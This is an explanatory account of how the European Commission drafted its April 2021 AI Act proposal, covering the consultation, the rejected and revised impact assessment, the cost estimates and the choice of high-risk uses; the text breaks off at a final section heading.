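# How the European Commission drafted the AI Act proposal of April 2021

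## What DG CONNECT was asked to write, 2018 to 2020

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI systems. It began as a proposal, COM(2021) 206, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit, amended it over three years and passed it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The proposal contained bans on a few uses of AI, duties for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment software, disclosure rules for systems such as chatbots, and very few requirements for other uses. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws, so everyone else had to work from the text its officials wrote in 2020 and early 2021.

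### The drafting team

The Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), one of the Commission's departments, drafted the proposal. Political responsibility lay with Margrethe Vestager, executive vice-president for "A Europe Fit for the Digital Age", and Thierry Breton, commissioner for the internal market.

Commission proposals do not name their authors, but interviewers have since credited this one to Gabriele Mazzini. Samila (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, calls him the Act's "chief architect and lead author", and Spence, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act from the person that wrote it*, gives him much the same title. Mazzini first worked for the EU in 2001. He left for the United States in 2009, worked there on a development project that used technology in low-income communities, and joined the Commission in 2017 to work on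 emerging technologies. He told Spence that the Commission decided to regulate AI in 2019. He left the Commission in July 2024 and now thinks the Act is "perhaps too broad", which may affect how he describes what the drafters originally wanted.

DG CONNECT also commissioned outside work, including the cost estimates it later relied on. Martin Ulbrich, in the robotics and AI unit of the department's Directorate A, was the contact official for the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

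### How a Commission proposal is made

The Commission has internal rules for preparing laws, which it calls "better regulation". In the edition of the guidelines that followed later in 2021, the European Commission (2021) tells staff to apply them proportionately and with common sense. For a major proposal the usual stages are these:

1. The lead department publishes an *inception impact assessment*, a short notice that describes the problem and sketches the options. Anyone may comment.
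2. The department runs a public consultation, normally an online questionnaire, often with workshops alongside.
3. It writes the *impact assessment* proper, a long report that compares the options with each other and with doing nothing.
4. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body inside the Commission, reads the draft report and gives a positive or negative opinion. After a negative opinion the department normally has to revise and resubmit.
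5. In the *interservice consultation*, other departments comment on the draft law and its supporting documents.
6. The commissioners adopt the proposal together and send it to Parliament and the Council.

The Commission followed these stages slightly out of order for the AI proposal, holding the main public consultation before the inception impact assessment. It also went through the fourth stage twice, so the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence*, which is positive, is a second opinion.

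### From ethics guidelines to a promise of law

When the Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018, it was resisting calls for new legislation. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, attribute this partly to timing, because the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, was only just taking effect. Officials believed it would guard against the risks of AI, and they could hardly call it outdated so soon. Industry was also warning that regulation would push Europe further behind the United States and China.

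So the Commission turned to voluntary ethics. In June 2018 it appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members, about half of them from industry and the rest from universities and civil society. (Yeung was a member and Smuha coordinated the group until July 2019, so their account is an insider's, and a fairly disappointed one.) After a public consultation that drew more than 500 submissions, the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines contain seven requirements:

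- oversight by people, who should keep control of their own decisions
- safety and technical reliability
- protection of privacy and careful handling of data
- openness about how a system works
- fair treatment of different groups, without discrimination
- attention to societal and environmental well-being
- clear responsibility for the results

The Commission endorsed them the same day. Nobody had to follow them.

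In its second document, from June 2019, the group asked for considerably more than in its first, though the document attracted much less attention. The group wanted new legal safeguards that followed a "risk-based approach", with stricter duties where the risk was greater, and a precautionary approach for AI whose risks were "unacceptable". It wanted public bodies to be required to follow the guidelines. It also asked the Commission to consider compulsory assessments for companies, including an assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

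A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, then president-elect of the Commission, promised to produce "legislation for a coordinated European approach on the human and ethical implications" of AI in her first 100 days in office. Smuha and Yeung write that "we will never know" whether the expert group had influenced her. Mazzini dates the decision to 2019, which is consistent with either possibility.

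Von der Leyen took office on 1 December 2019, so the 100 days ended in March 2020. Before that deadline, on 19 February, the Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options and invites comment. The legislative proposal followed fourteen months later.

### The White Paper and its two-part test

In the White Paper, the European Commission based its argument mainly on gaps in existing law. EU product-safety rules generally did not cover services, and outside a few sectors it was unclear whether they covered software sold on its own. They also focused on risks present at the time of sale, although an AI system can change afterwards through updates or further learning. Several member states were exploring their own AI laws, which could leave a company selling across the EU facing different rules in each country. The Commission concluded only that new legislation specifically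 on AI "may be needed".

The new duties would apply only to high-risk AI. To count as high-risk, an application would generally have to meet two conditions together:

- **A risky sector.** The application belongs to a sector where significant risks are likely, given what people typically do there. The law would list these sectors exhaustively. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as asylum, border control, the courts and social security.
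- **A risky use.** Within that sector, the particular use is itself likely to create significant risks. Signs of this include legal effects on a person, a danger of injury or death, and effects that people cannot reasonably avoid.

The second condition was meant to exempt harmless software. Healthcare might well be a risky sector, but a fault in a hospital's appointment system would not normally justify legislation.

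The Commission then made exceptions to its test. AI used in recruitment, or in situations affecting workers' rights, would always be high-risk whatever the sector, and so would remote biometric identification (identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other body data with a database). No list of sectors could have covered recruitment, since every sector hires people. DG CONNECT later dropped the sector condition, reasoning that broad sectors were little help in finding risky uses.

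For applications that passed the test, the European Commission proposed six kinds of requirement:

| Requirement | What it could involve |
|---|---|
| Training data | Data broad enough to cover dangerous situations, and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination |
| Records | Documentation of the data and training methods; in some cases the data sets themselves |
| Information | A statement of what the system can do, its limits and its expected accuracy; notice to people that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious |
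| Robustness and accuracy | Reproducible results, tolerance of errors, resistance to attack |
| Human oversight | Depending on the use: human approval before a decision takes effect, human review afterwards, a stop button, or limits in the design |
| Remote biometric identification | Specific extra requirements, with a "broad European debate" to come on what might justify its use in public places |

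Most of this recognisably comes from the expert group's seven requirements. The Commission moved fairness and privacy under training data, and left privacy largely to existing law. Societal and environmental well-being has no counterpart in the table, and the Commission later listed it among the requirements it had discarded.

The Commission wanted enforcement to start before sale, with a prior conformity assessment to check that a high-risk system met the requirements. This might include testing, certification or an inspection of the algorithms and data. Where the EU already had such checks for a product, the AI check would become part of them. A system that failed because of its training data might have to be retrained in the EU. Companies outside Europe would have the same duties as companies inside it, and each duty would fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk, either the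 developer or the "deployer" who used the system. (The term "deployer" became "user" in the 2021 proposal and "deployer" again in the 2024 Act.) For systems below high risk, the Commission suggested a voluntary quality label, with requirements that became binding once a company chose to use it.

Smuha and Yeung object that the Commission ignored the expert group's advice on unacceptable risks. They are right about this, because the White Paper only separates high-risk AI from other AI and has no category of banned uses. They also object to borrowing the checks used for toys and radio equipment, because an AI system that helps run a public service is embedded in an institution in a way that a toy is not. That objection applies at least as strongly to the 2021 proposal, whose drafters kept the product-safety approach and built on it.

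### The consultation

The Commission took comments on the White Paper from 19 February to 14 June 2020. Official documents put the number of contributions at either 1,215 or more than 1,250. AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020) helps explain the difference, since the larger figure includes position papers sent in without a questionnaire.

Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported that 42% of respondents wanted a new regulatory framework, 33% thought changes to existing laws could be enough, and only 3% considered current law sufficient.

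Respondents were more divided over limiting the new duties to high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) reports that 42.5% supported the limit and 30.6% doubted it. Industry respondents were the most favourable, with 54.6% in agreement. Among small and medium-sized companies, 51% were for the limit and 21% against. A clear majority of large companies favoured it, and academic institutions also tended to favour it. More civil society organisations opposed the limit than supported it.

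EU citizens made up 45% of the opponents, civil society 18% and academic and research institutions 15%, in each case more than the group's share of all respondents. Academics leaned in favour but were still over-represented among the opponents, which could happen if a smaller share of them than of other respondents skipped the question or had no opinion.

The respondents chose to take part, so the results are not a representative poll of Europeans. Even at face value, the figures support legislating more strongly than they support the particular boundary the Commission planned to set.

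In written responses, people criticised that line for different reasons. The Open Society European Policy Institute (2021), which works on human rights, rejected the plan to regulate only high-risk uses and asked for a law with a wider scope. The German think tank cep liked the limit because it avoided the harm of strict regulation, but complained in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that nobody could tell when a risk became "significant". The Scottish Government found the two-part test clear but worried that it was too simple for complex cases, in its response *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*.

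### What governments and Parliament asked for

In July 2020 the Commission published its inception impact assessment, which drew more than 130 comments. By then the other institutions were sending their own requests, which were not all consistent with one another.

Some governments favoured lighter rules. In its conclusions of 9 June 2020, the Council asked the Commission to include a voluntary labelling scheme, and ministries from 14 member states repeated the request in a joint "non-paper", an informal position paper. The Commission cites the non-paper only for its support of labelling. Read only as support for labelling, the non-paper posed little difficulty for the plan, because a label for low-risk AI is compatible with binding rules for high-risk AI.

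The European Council, the EU's heads of state and government, met on 1 and 2 October 2020 and called for a clear determination of which AI applications should count as high-risk, which it left to the Commission. On 21 October the Council presidency issued conclusions on AI and fundamental rights and asked for action on opacity, complexity, bias and the partly unpredictable behaviour of some systems.

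Parliament was much more specific. On 20 October it adopted resolutions on AI ethics, liability and copyright. The ethics resolution recommended that the Commission propose legislation. It also called for a two-part test very like the White Paper's, with exhaustive lists of risky sectors and risky uses, and a system would have to fall under both. The listed sectors included employment, education, healthcare, defence, banking and insurance. DG CONNECT dropped the sector condition after Parliament had endorsed it.

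The European Commission justified the proposal by citing a mandate from the heads of government, Parliament's request for a law, and the answers to the consultation. DG CONNECT had to define an AI system, define high-risk AI, and write common rules to make AI systems on the EU market trustworthy. The Commission planned to address compensation for people harmed by AI in a separate proposal in late 2021 or early 2022, and to revise its laws on machinery and general product safety separately.

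## The impact assessment and its rejection, November 2020 to March 2021

By autumn 2020, DG CONNECT had been asked for a law and had a fairly clear idea of what it wanted. It still needed the Regulatory Scrutiny Board to approve its impact assessment, but the Board rejected the first version. In April 2021 the Commission published a rewritten version, which described the options more fully than the first.

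### The five options

In the published impact assessment, the European Commission compared five options with a baseline of no AI-specific law. The costs below are its estimates for the whole EU by 2025.

| Option | What it would do | Cost of meeting the requirements | Cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | Companies that join must meet the requirements and may display an EU label | €0 to €3 billion | None |
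| 2. Sector-by-sector laws | Separate rules for particular uses, each with its own definitions and enforcement | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3. One law for high-risk AI | Some bans, binding requirements for high-risk systems, disclosure duties for a few others | €100–500 million | About €100 million |
| 3+. The same, plus voluntary codes | As option 3, with industry codes of conduct for other AI | €100–500 million, and up to €3 billion if companies adopt codes widely | Slightly above €100 million |
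| 4. One law for all AI | The same requirements for every system, whatever its risk | About €3 billion | €1–3 billion |

DG CONNECT chose option 3+. It expected the voluntary label to do too little, because nobody could predict how many companies would join. Governments under public pressure might then pass their own laws and split the EU market.

Sector-by-sector laws would have let legislators fit the rules to each use, as the EU already does for drones and trading algorithms. But legislators tend to pass such laws after a problem has become obvious, and one system could fall under several of them with conflicting definitions of AI. DG CONNECT could not estimate what this option would cost, so it based its rejection on delay and inconsistency.

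A law covering all AI would have protected people no better in risky cases than option 3. In other cases it would have increased trust only marginally, and small companies would have faced compliance costs even for harmless software.

The codes of conduct are the only difference between options 3 and 3+. Industry would write them without EU approval, and a company that broke a code it had signed could face action for an unfair commercial practice. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) justifies option 3+ as offering proportionate safeguards at minimal cost. The option was also close to what business wanted. Among respondents to the inception impact assessment who favoured a mix of measures, nearly 40% chose soft law combined with binding rules for high-risk AI, and most of these were companies and business associations.

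The comparison is less rigorous than it looks in the table. DG CONNECT did not quantify any of the benefits, so nobody could weigh them against the costs. The label, the high-risk law and the law for all AI would also have used the same five requirements, so comparing them could not show whether those requirements were the right ones.

### The negative opinion

DG CONNECT submitted its first draft on 18 November 2020. The Board discussed it on 16 December and issued a negative opinion two days later. If the Board had issued a second negative opinion, only the vice-president for interinstitutional relations could have let the proposal go forward under the Commission's working methods.

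The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both opinions. In the negative one, the Board found four main faults:

- **The options had little content.** DG CONNECT had concentrated on the legal form of each option and written too little about what each would require. It had left some options out and had not explained why it discarded others.
- **The central choices lacked reasons.** The Board wanted "a firm justification" for the choice of "the four prohibited practices", and evidence for the high-risk list and the obligations. It also asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks in systems that are complex, unpredictable and constantly adapting.
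- **The costs were unclear.** The Board could not tell how large they were for the systems the law would cover, or whether they would keep small firms out of the market.
- **The link to liability law was unclear.** A company that expects to pay compensation for harm already has a reason to prevent it, so the Board wanted to know how the AI law and the planned liability rules would share the work.

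The Board also had smaller complaints. It asked how a changing list of high-risk systems could give companies legal certainty, and what the Commission had learned from the United States, China and South Korea. It wanted a fairer account of minority views in the consultation, and some description of what success would look like.

The Board objected that commissioners could not make an informed decision without seeing the alternatives. It did not call the bans or the high-risk rules a mistake. DG CONNECT may have weighed the alternatives in documents it never published, but by November 2020 it had settled on four bans, and the assessment did not explain why. The draft regulation that later leaked reportedly dates from January 2021, so officials were already writing the law's articles while colleagues were still revising the justification for them.

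### The second attempt

The Board received the new version on 23 February 2021, according to its opinion, or on 22 February, according to DG CONNECT's record. It reviewed the report in writing, without a meeting, and gave a positive opinion. The published cover is dated 22 March.

DG CONNECT had added a summary of what each option contained and a list of the alternatives it had discarded. These are some of the entries:

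| Question | DG CONNECT's choice | What it discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The five general ones from the White Paper | Environmental and societal well-being, social responsibility, gender equality, privacy, redress |
| Disclosure duties outside high-risk AI | Chatbots and deepfakes | Automated decisions that affect people; profiling and micro-targeting |
| Time of enforcement | Before and after sale | Only before, or only after |
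| Cooperation between countries | A European AI Board | No cooperation at EU level |
| Encouragement for other AI | Codes of conduct | A voluntary label |

The list also covers bans that DG CONNECT considered and dropped, and other ways to classify and check high-risk systems. Some of its reasons are specific. For example, the European Commission found well-being and social responsibility too vague for a legal act. Other entries seem to be there to fill the table, such as the option of no cooperation at EU level, which is hard to imagine in an EU regulation.

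On liability, DG CONNECT replied that the AI law would reduce risks before harm occurred, while the liability rules would compensate people afterwards. The Board gave the separate liability proposal a "positive with reservations" opinion in 2022, according to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022).

The Board had also asked whether companies would develop high-risk AI outside Europe. DG CONNECT saw no reason for them to move, since a foreign supplier would have to meet the same requirements to sell in the EU. It accepted that investment might shift towards uses the law did not cover, and that some products might become unprofitable. It gave the example of recruitment software that would be profitable only if its supplier did not have to stop it from discriminating against women, and argued that the right to equal treatment should take precedence in such a case.

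The Board's opinion was positive, but it still complained that DG CONNECT had neither justified its cost levels nor given their sources. The Board still could not judge whether the costs would shut out small firms. DG CONNECT had to deal with this before the interservice consultation. If the Board issued its opinion on the date on the cover, 30 days remained for the corrections, the consultation and the commissioners' adoption of the proposal.

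The corrections show signs of haste. DG CONNECT added a passage conceding that support for small firms would not fully offset their costs, and that some firms might stay out of some high-risk markets. But slightly earlier in the same chapter, it still concluded that the requirements "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises).

### How DG CONNECT reached €100–500 million

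The figures came originally from a team of outside consultants led by Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS. They used the Standard Cost Model, a common method for estimating the cost of regulation. For each requirement, they listed the tasks a company would have to do, estimated the time, multiplied it by an hourly wage of €32, and added any purchases or extra staff. They assumed that an average AI system cost €170,000 to develop.

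From there the European Commission worked as follows:

1. It added three costs for each system: €2,763 for data, €4,390 for documentation and €3,627 for information to users. The sum is €10,780, which it rounded to about €10,000.
2. It took off roughly a third for work that companies would do without a law, leaving €6,000–7,000.
3. It compared this with the €170,000 system and got "roughly 4-5%".
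4. It applied that percentage to a high forecast of EU investment in AI in 2025, €65 billion. This gave about €3 billion if the law covered all AI.
5. It assumed that 5–15% of applications would be high-risk, and arrived at €100–500 million.

The arithmetic is imprecise in two steps. The percentage in step 3 is too high, since €6,000–7,000 is 3.5–4.1% of €170,000. In step 5, 5–15% of €3 billion is €150–450 million, but DG CONNECT used a wider, rounder range. Neither discrepancy matters much, because the uncertainty in the inputs is far larger.

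The €170,000 came from three web pages about AI pricing, published by commercial firms. The investment forecast could have been €30 billion instead of €65 billion, which would have halved the total. Most experts at a workshop in October 2020 told the consultants that the wage of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. DG CONNECT answered that its critics worked in richer economies and that an EU average was reasonable. Nearly all of the €10,780 is staff time, so doubling the wage would roughly double that figure.

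The one-third discount is a forecast for 2025. In their study for the European Commission, the consultants assumed that the best-prepared sector, information technology, could avoid at most half the cost through its existing practices. They assumed smaller savings for other sectors, based on how much data each sector used, and expected these sectors to steadily catch up. By their figures, the average saving was about 9% in 2020 and would reach 36% in 2025. They expected the law to take effect in 2022, but Parliament and the Council did not pass it until 2024. The high-risk duties did not yet apply in 2025, so nobody can check the forecast against what companies spent that year.

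### The costs left out

The consultants estimated the cost of five requirements, but DG CONNECT included only three in its total. It left out robustness and accuracy, at €10,733 per system, because any competent supplier already has to make its product work. It also left out human oversight, at €7,764, which it counted as a yearly cost for the organisation using the system.

| | DG CONNECT | Consultants |
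|---|---|---|
| Requirements, per system | €6,000–7,000 | €29,277, or €18,629 after the discount |
| High-risk share | 5–15% | 10% |
| EU total for 2025, excluding outside checks | €100–500 million | €347–726 million |
| Outside check, per system | €3,000–7,500, plus audit fees | €16,800–23,000 |
| New quality-management system | Not counted | €193,000–330,050 including the first product, then €71,400 a year |

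Leaving out robustness was reasonable, but DG CONNECT then cut the remaining costs by a third to account for work that companies do anyway. The consultants' discount for such work across all five requirements was €10,648 per system. Leaving out robustness had already removed slightly more than that, so DG CONNECT probably counted some of the same savings twice, though the overlap may not be exact because the consultants calculated their discount by sector and not by requirement. The consultants also described their €29,277 as an annual cost, whereas DG CONNECT listed its €6,000–7,000 as a one-off cost.

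DG CONNECT called its result a theoretical maximum, arguing that many companies already met some of the requirements. That description is hard to defend because the total omits two requirements, though it would be fair for the consultants' full figure.

The largest gap is the cost of setting up a quality management system, the documented procedures by which a company controls how it designs, tests and monitors its products. The proposal would require suppliers of high-risk AI to have such a system, but DG CONNECT left out this cost because it presumed that these suppliers generally had one already. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices but much less so for a start-up selling recruitment software. The consultants warned that the upfront cost could keep small firms out of the market.

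Their figures have a narrow basis too. They come mainly from Koen Cobbaert, a health-software specialist at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. Six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey thought his estimates were the most realistic. The figures also include outside audits that most stand-alone high-risk systems would not need, because the proposal lets their suppliers do the checks internally.

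The European Commission compared compliance costs of €6,000–7,000 with the average annual value added of a small or medium-sized firm, which it put at €174,000. But by the consultants' formula, even a firm with almost no staff would pay far more, about €167,000 in its first year, if it had to build a quality-management system and go through the audits.

### The share of systems that would be high-risk

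DG CONNECT had no data to support the range of 5–15%. It reasoned that few systems should qualify as high-risk because the category was meant to be exceptional, and it acknowledged that legislators had not yet decided the list. The consultants, whose figure was 10%, also acknowledged that the true share was unknown and would depend on the definition, and that companies might avoid regulated uses once the law applied.

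Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, later challenged these estimates in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* and asked for a substitute assessment by Parliament's own impact-assessment unit. He argued that the sectors containing high-risk uses made up as much as 35% of the European economy. That figure covers the whole of each sector, including software that need not be high-risk, such as a hospital's appointment system.

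Voss had a stronger case about the €32 wage and the legal fees, which the consultants had deliberately excluded. The Board had complained that it could not tell what the costs were, so Voss was wrong to think it had rejected the first draft for predicting high costs.

He also put the one-off cost of a quality-management system at €400,000 or more, enough to cut the profits of a company with €10 million in turnover by 40%. The nearest figure in the consultants' study is €401,450, the top of their range for a company with 100 employees. It includes the first product and a year of running costs. But most small firms have far less than €10 million in turnover, and even the bottom of that range, €264,400, could be prohibitive for them.

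## Product-safety law as the model, and the list of high-risk uses

Many of these costs arise because DG CONNECT based the proposal on the New Legislative Framework (NLF), the EU's standard design for laws on the safety of toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices. Such laws ordinarily require quality management, technical files and checks before sale. DG CONNECT made few changes to the design, and then had to decide which AI systems it should cover.

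### How the framework works

For a high-risk AI system, the steps in the proposal are these:

1. The law states broad requirements, for example that people must be able to oversee the system. It leaves open how to meet them.
2. The Commission asks the European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write standards with the technical detail. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it complies. Providers may use other methods, but then they have to show that those are good enough.
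3. Before sale, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, or a *notified body* does it. This is an outside organisation that a national government has authorised to check products.
4. The provider signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and may then sell the system throughout the EU.
5. After sale, national market surveillance authorities follow up complaints and inspect systems. They can demand documents and source code, order a recall and impose fines.

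A lift normally stays the same after inspection, but some AI systems continue to learn. DG CONNECT therefore wanted providers to describe planned changes in the technical documentation, so that the assessment would cover those changes as well as the system. A substantial change outside the plan would require a new assessment. The European Commission compares this with an idea that the US Food and Drug Administration raised for medical software in 2019.

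### Why DG CONNECT chose it

The most practical reason was that many risky products containing AI already went through these checks. In *Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, slides presented to national governments in September 2021, the DG CONNECT official Gross (2021) described the law as "an NLF-type framework" that would fit smoothly with existing product laws. The same notified bodies and authorities would carry out the checks, so the maker of a surgical robot would not need a second inspection regime for its software.

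DG CONNECT also wanted rules that could keep up with the technology. Parliament and the Council take years to amend a law, while standards bodies revise their documents regularly. European standards bodies also coordinate with their international counterparts, which might spare companies from following different technical rules in different regions.

Neither reason explains why the same design should apply to recruitment or welfare benefits, where there was no product law to fit in with. The impact assessment considers an alternative in which product-style checks would have applied only to safety risks. For systems that threatened people's rights, providers would have had to supply documentation and information, and the organisations using the systems would have had heavier risk-management duties. The European Commission rejected this because fundamental-rights law already bound the users,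 while the gaps concerned the providers. That is a good argument for giving providers duties, but a less convincing one against giving users more, since an employer decides how far to trust a ranking of candidates and whether anyone reads the rejected applications.

The legal basis also favoured the product-safety model. Academics at the University of Aberdeen observed that the proposal was justified mainly by market integration, in which the EU replaces differing national rules that obstruct trade with uniform ones. Mazzini gave a similar account in an interview with the trade association Euralarm, published by in-security.eu as *Artificial Intelligence Act*. He said the overall aim was consistent rules across the EU, which would give companies legal certainty and encourage investment. Product law is the EU's usual means of setting such rules. Mazzini's later complaint that the Act is "perhaps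 too broad" fits poorly with this history, because much of the breadth comes from putting medical devices, recruitment and policing under one set of requirements.

### The two routes to high-risk status

An AI system could become high-risk because of the product it belonged to or because Annex III listed its use.

Under the product route, a system had to meet two conditions. First, it had to be a product under one of the laws in Annex II, or a safety component of such a product. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Second, the product law had to require a check by someone other than the manufacturer. Gross explained that DG CONNECT treated this outside check as a sign of high risk. DG CONNECT could therefore rely on judgements that legislators had already made about products such as lifts or pressure equipment.

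Section A of Annex II listed twelve NLF laws, covering products from toys to medical devices. Section B listed older-style laws on vehicles, aircraft, ships and trains. Most of the technical detail in those fields is in the law itself or in further Commission rules, and public authorities play a larger part in approving products. Three examples show how much the difference between the sections matters in practice.

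EU law treats software that suggests a diagnosis as a medical device in its own right. If the device rules require a notified body (an independent assessor) to check the software, the proposal classes it as high-risk AI and adds the AI requirements to the same check. The assessor still weighs medical benefit against risk. Medical software that the manufacturer may certify alone is not high-risk under this rule.

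No product-safety law covers hiring software, but Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The provider assesses the software itself before sale, and no outside examination is required. It confirms that its quality-management system complies with the rules, checks the technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. It then registers the system in a public EU database.

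The European Commission defended these internal checks by arguing that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, and it relied on stronger enforcement after sale. The most popular answer in the consultation, at 62%, was a combination of checks before and after sale, while 28% of respondents supported outside assessment of high-risk systems and 21% supported self-assessment.

A car's lane-keeping system could kill someone if it failed, and an authority has to approve the car, but almost nothing in the proposal applied to the system directly because motor-vehicle law is in section B. The Commission would have to take the AI requirements into account when it wrote future vehicle rules, and the carmaker would have no new duties until it did. The 2024 Act kept this arrangement. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*,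 the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines give lane assistance as an example of a safety component. Such a system can therefore be high-risk in law without the Act's main duties applying to it.

### How DG CONNECT made the list

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had asked for evidence to support the high-risk list. DG CONNECT responded with a method that started from 132 applications in a draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Use cases* (2021), a catalogue from two international standards bodies. It includes credit scoring, computer-aided diagnosis, forecasts of commodity prices and a system called "Loan in 7 minutes". The catalogue lists what people build with AI, so there was no particular reason to expect it to include the most harmful uses. DG CONNECT added candidates from Parliament's list, the White Paper consultation and its own research.

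It then screened this pool against ten criteria. Five were about the harm: how widely people used the system, whether it had already caused harm or serious concern, how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, and whether it could cause more than one kind. The other five were about the position of the people affected: whether they could avoid the system, whether they were vulnerable in relation to whoever used it, whether the outcome was reversible, whether they had effective legal remedies, and whether existing EU law already dealt with the risk.

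These questions are sensible but do not produce a ranking. In his second presentation, *Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*, given two weeks after the first, Gross (2021) showed governments a sample entry from the assessment's annex. The entry covers remote biometric identification and has columns for the potential harms, the most relevant criteria and the evidence, which includes court rulings, regulators' opinions and tests of face-recognition software. There is no score, and the criteria have no weights, so another team could apply the same method to the same material and draw up a different list.

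The European Commission conceded that "robust and representative evidence for harms inflicted by the use of AI is scarce" and blamed a lack of data and of ways to monitor the technology. The proposed duty to report serious incidents would help supply such data, but only after the law took effect.

The list covered eight areas. Gross gave examples of what was on it and what was not:

| Area | On the list | Not on the list |
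|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification | Searching video footage for a suspect | Unlocking a phone with a face |
| Critical infrastructure | Managing the traffic of self-driving cars | Managing maritime traffic |
| Education | Screening applications for admission | A chatbot on a school website |
| Employment | Filtering job applications; allocating tasks to Uber drivers | Spell-checking job adverts; running the payroll |
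| Essential services and benefits | Deciding eligibility for housing benefit | Credit scores for companies |
| Law enforcement | Predicting whether an offender will reoffend | No example given |
| Migration and border control | Sorting visa applications by priority | Assigning visa applications to case handlers |
| Justice | Recommending the outcome of a case | Anonymising judgments |

Some of the list's boundaries have little to do with risk. The list left out maritime traffic because the infrastructure entry named only road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also exempted small financial companies that built credit-scoring tools for their own customers, although being refused credit does an applicant the same harm whatever the lender's size. The 2024 Act replaces this exemption with one for systems that detect financial fraud, and its list also covers the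 pricing of life and health insurance.

Parliament had asked for several uses that DG CONNECT left off its high-risk list. Algorithmic trading already had detailed rules. Military AI was outside the proposal's scope because the EU treaties deal with foreign and security policy separately. For elections and political campaigns, DG CONNECT relied on two other proposals, one on digital services and one on electronic privacy. It thought existing law was sufficient for brokering, taxation and emissions control, and added that there was too little evidence of harm from AI in those fields. Existing law was the stronger reason, since DG CONNECT had accepted scarce evidence for the uses it did list. Parliament and the Council later added systems for influencing elections or voting behaviour to the list.

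### Changing the list

The Commission could add uses to Annex III without a new law, but it could not remove any. New uses had to fall within the eight existing areas and pose a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* (2022) objected that a dangerous use outside those areas could not be added until legislators amended the Act. DG CONNECT had rejected the White Paper's sector test, but its own areas limited future additions in a similar way.

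The 2024 Act lets the Commission delete and modify uses as well as add them, but new ones still have to fit the eight areas. For its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission asked national governments whether the list needed changing. Many saw no need, and seven confirmed this in writing. They generally thought changes premature because the high-risk rules were not yet in force. The Commission does not have to review the areas themselves until August 2028.

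### Two rejected ideas that came back

DG CONNECT also considered letting providers classify their own systems, using general criteria in the law. The European Commission admitted that this might catch risky uses its list had missed. It rejected the idea because companies would face uncertainty and extra cost to find out whether the law applied to them. Gross likewise defended the fixed list because a company could check it "easily and immediately".

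Self-classification returned in Article 6(3) of the 2024 Act, but it works in the opposite direction. A provider whose system is in Annex III may now conclude that it is not high-risk after all. The German regulator sets out four grounds in Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement
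- it only prepares for an assessment

None of the exceptions in Article 6(3) applies if the system profiles people. The 2021 version could have extended the law to unlisted uses, whereas Article 6(3) can only exclude listed ones.

Companies now have more to interpret than Gross suggested. The 2024 Act required guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission published drafts in three parts on 19 May and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) calls Article 6(3) a "filter" and explains its conditions at length. The part on products, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), says an exhaustive list of high-risk products is not feasible.

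The law firm William Fry thinks the European Commission has resisted pressure to read the high-risk category broadly. But hiring software still counts as high-risk. On its help site for the Act, the Commission gives the example of a company that screens CVs for apprenticeships, and finds that no exception applies.

The other idea to return was an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Canada already used something like it for public-sector algorithms, and the Council of Europe and the EU's own Fundamental Rights Agency recommended it. DG CONNECT thought it unnecessary because most users of high-risk AI would already have to assess the risks to personal data under privacy law and could interpret that duty broadly. Parliament and the Council evidently did not want to rely on that. Article 27 of the 2024 Act requires the assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public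 services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It does not require one from most private employers that use hiring software.

Banks are among those affected. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, by Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, proposes a questionnaire and a matrix for assessing that impact. Staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo helped write it.

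### Can product law protect rights?

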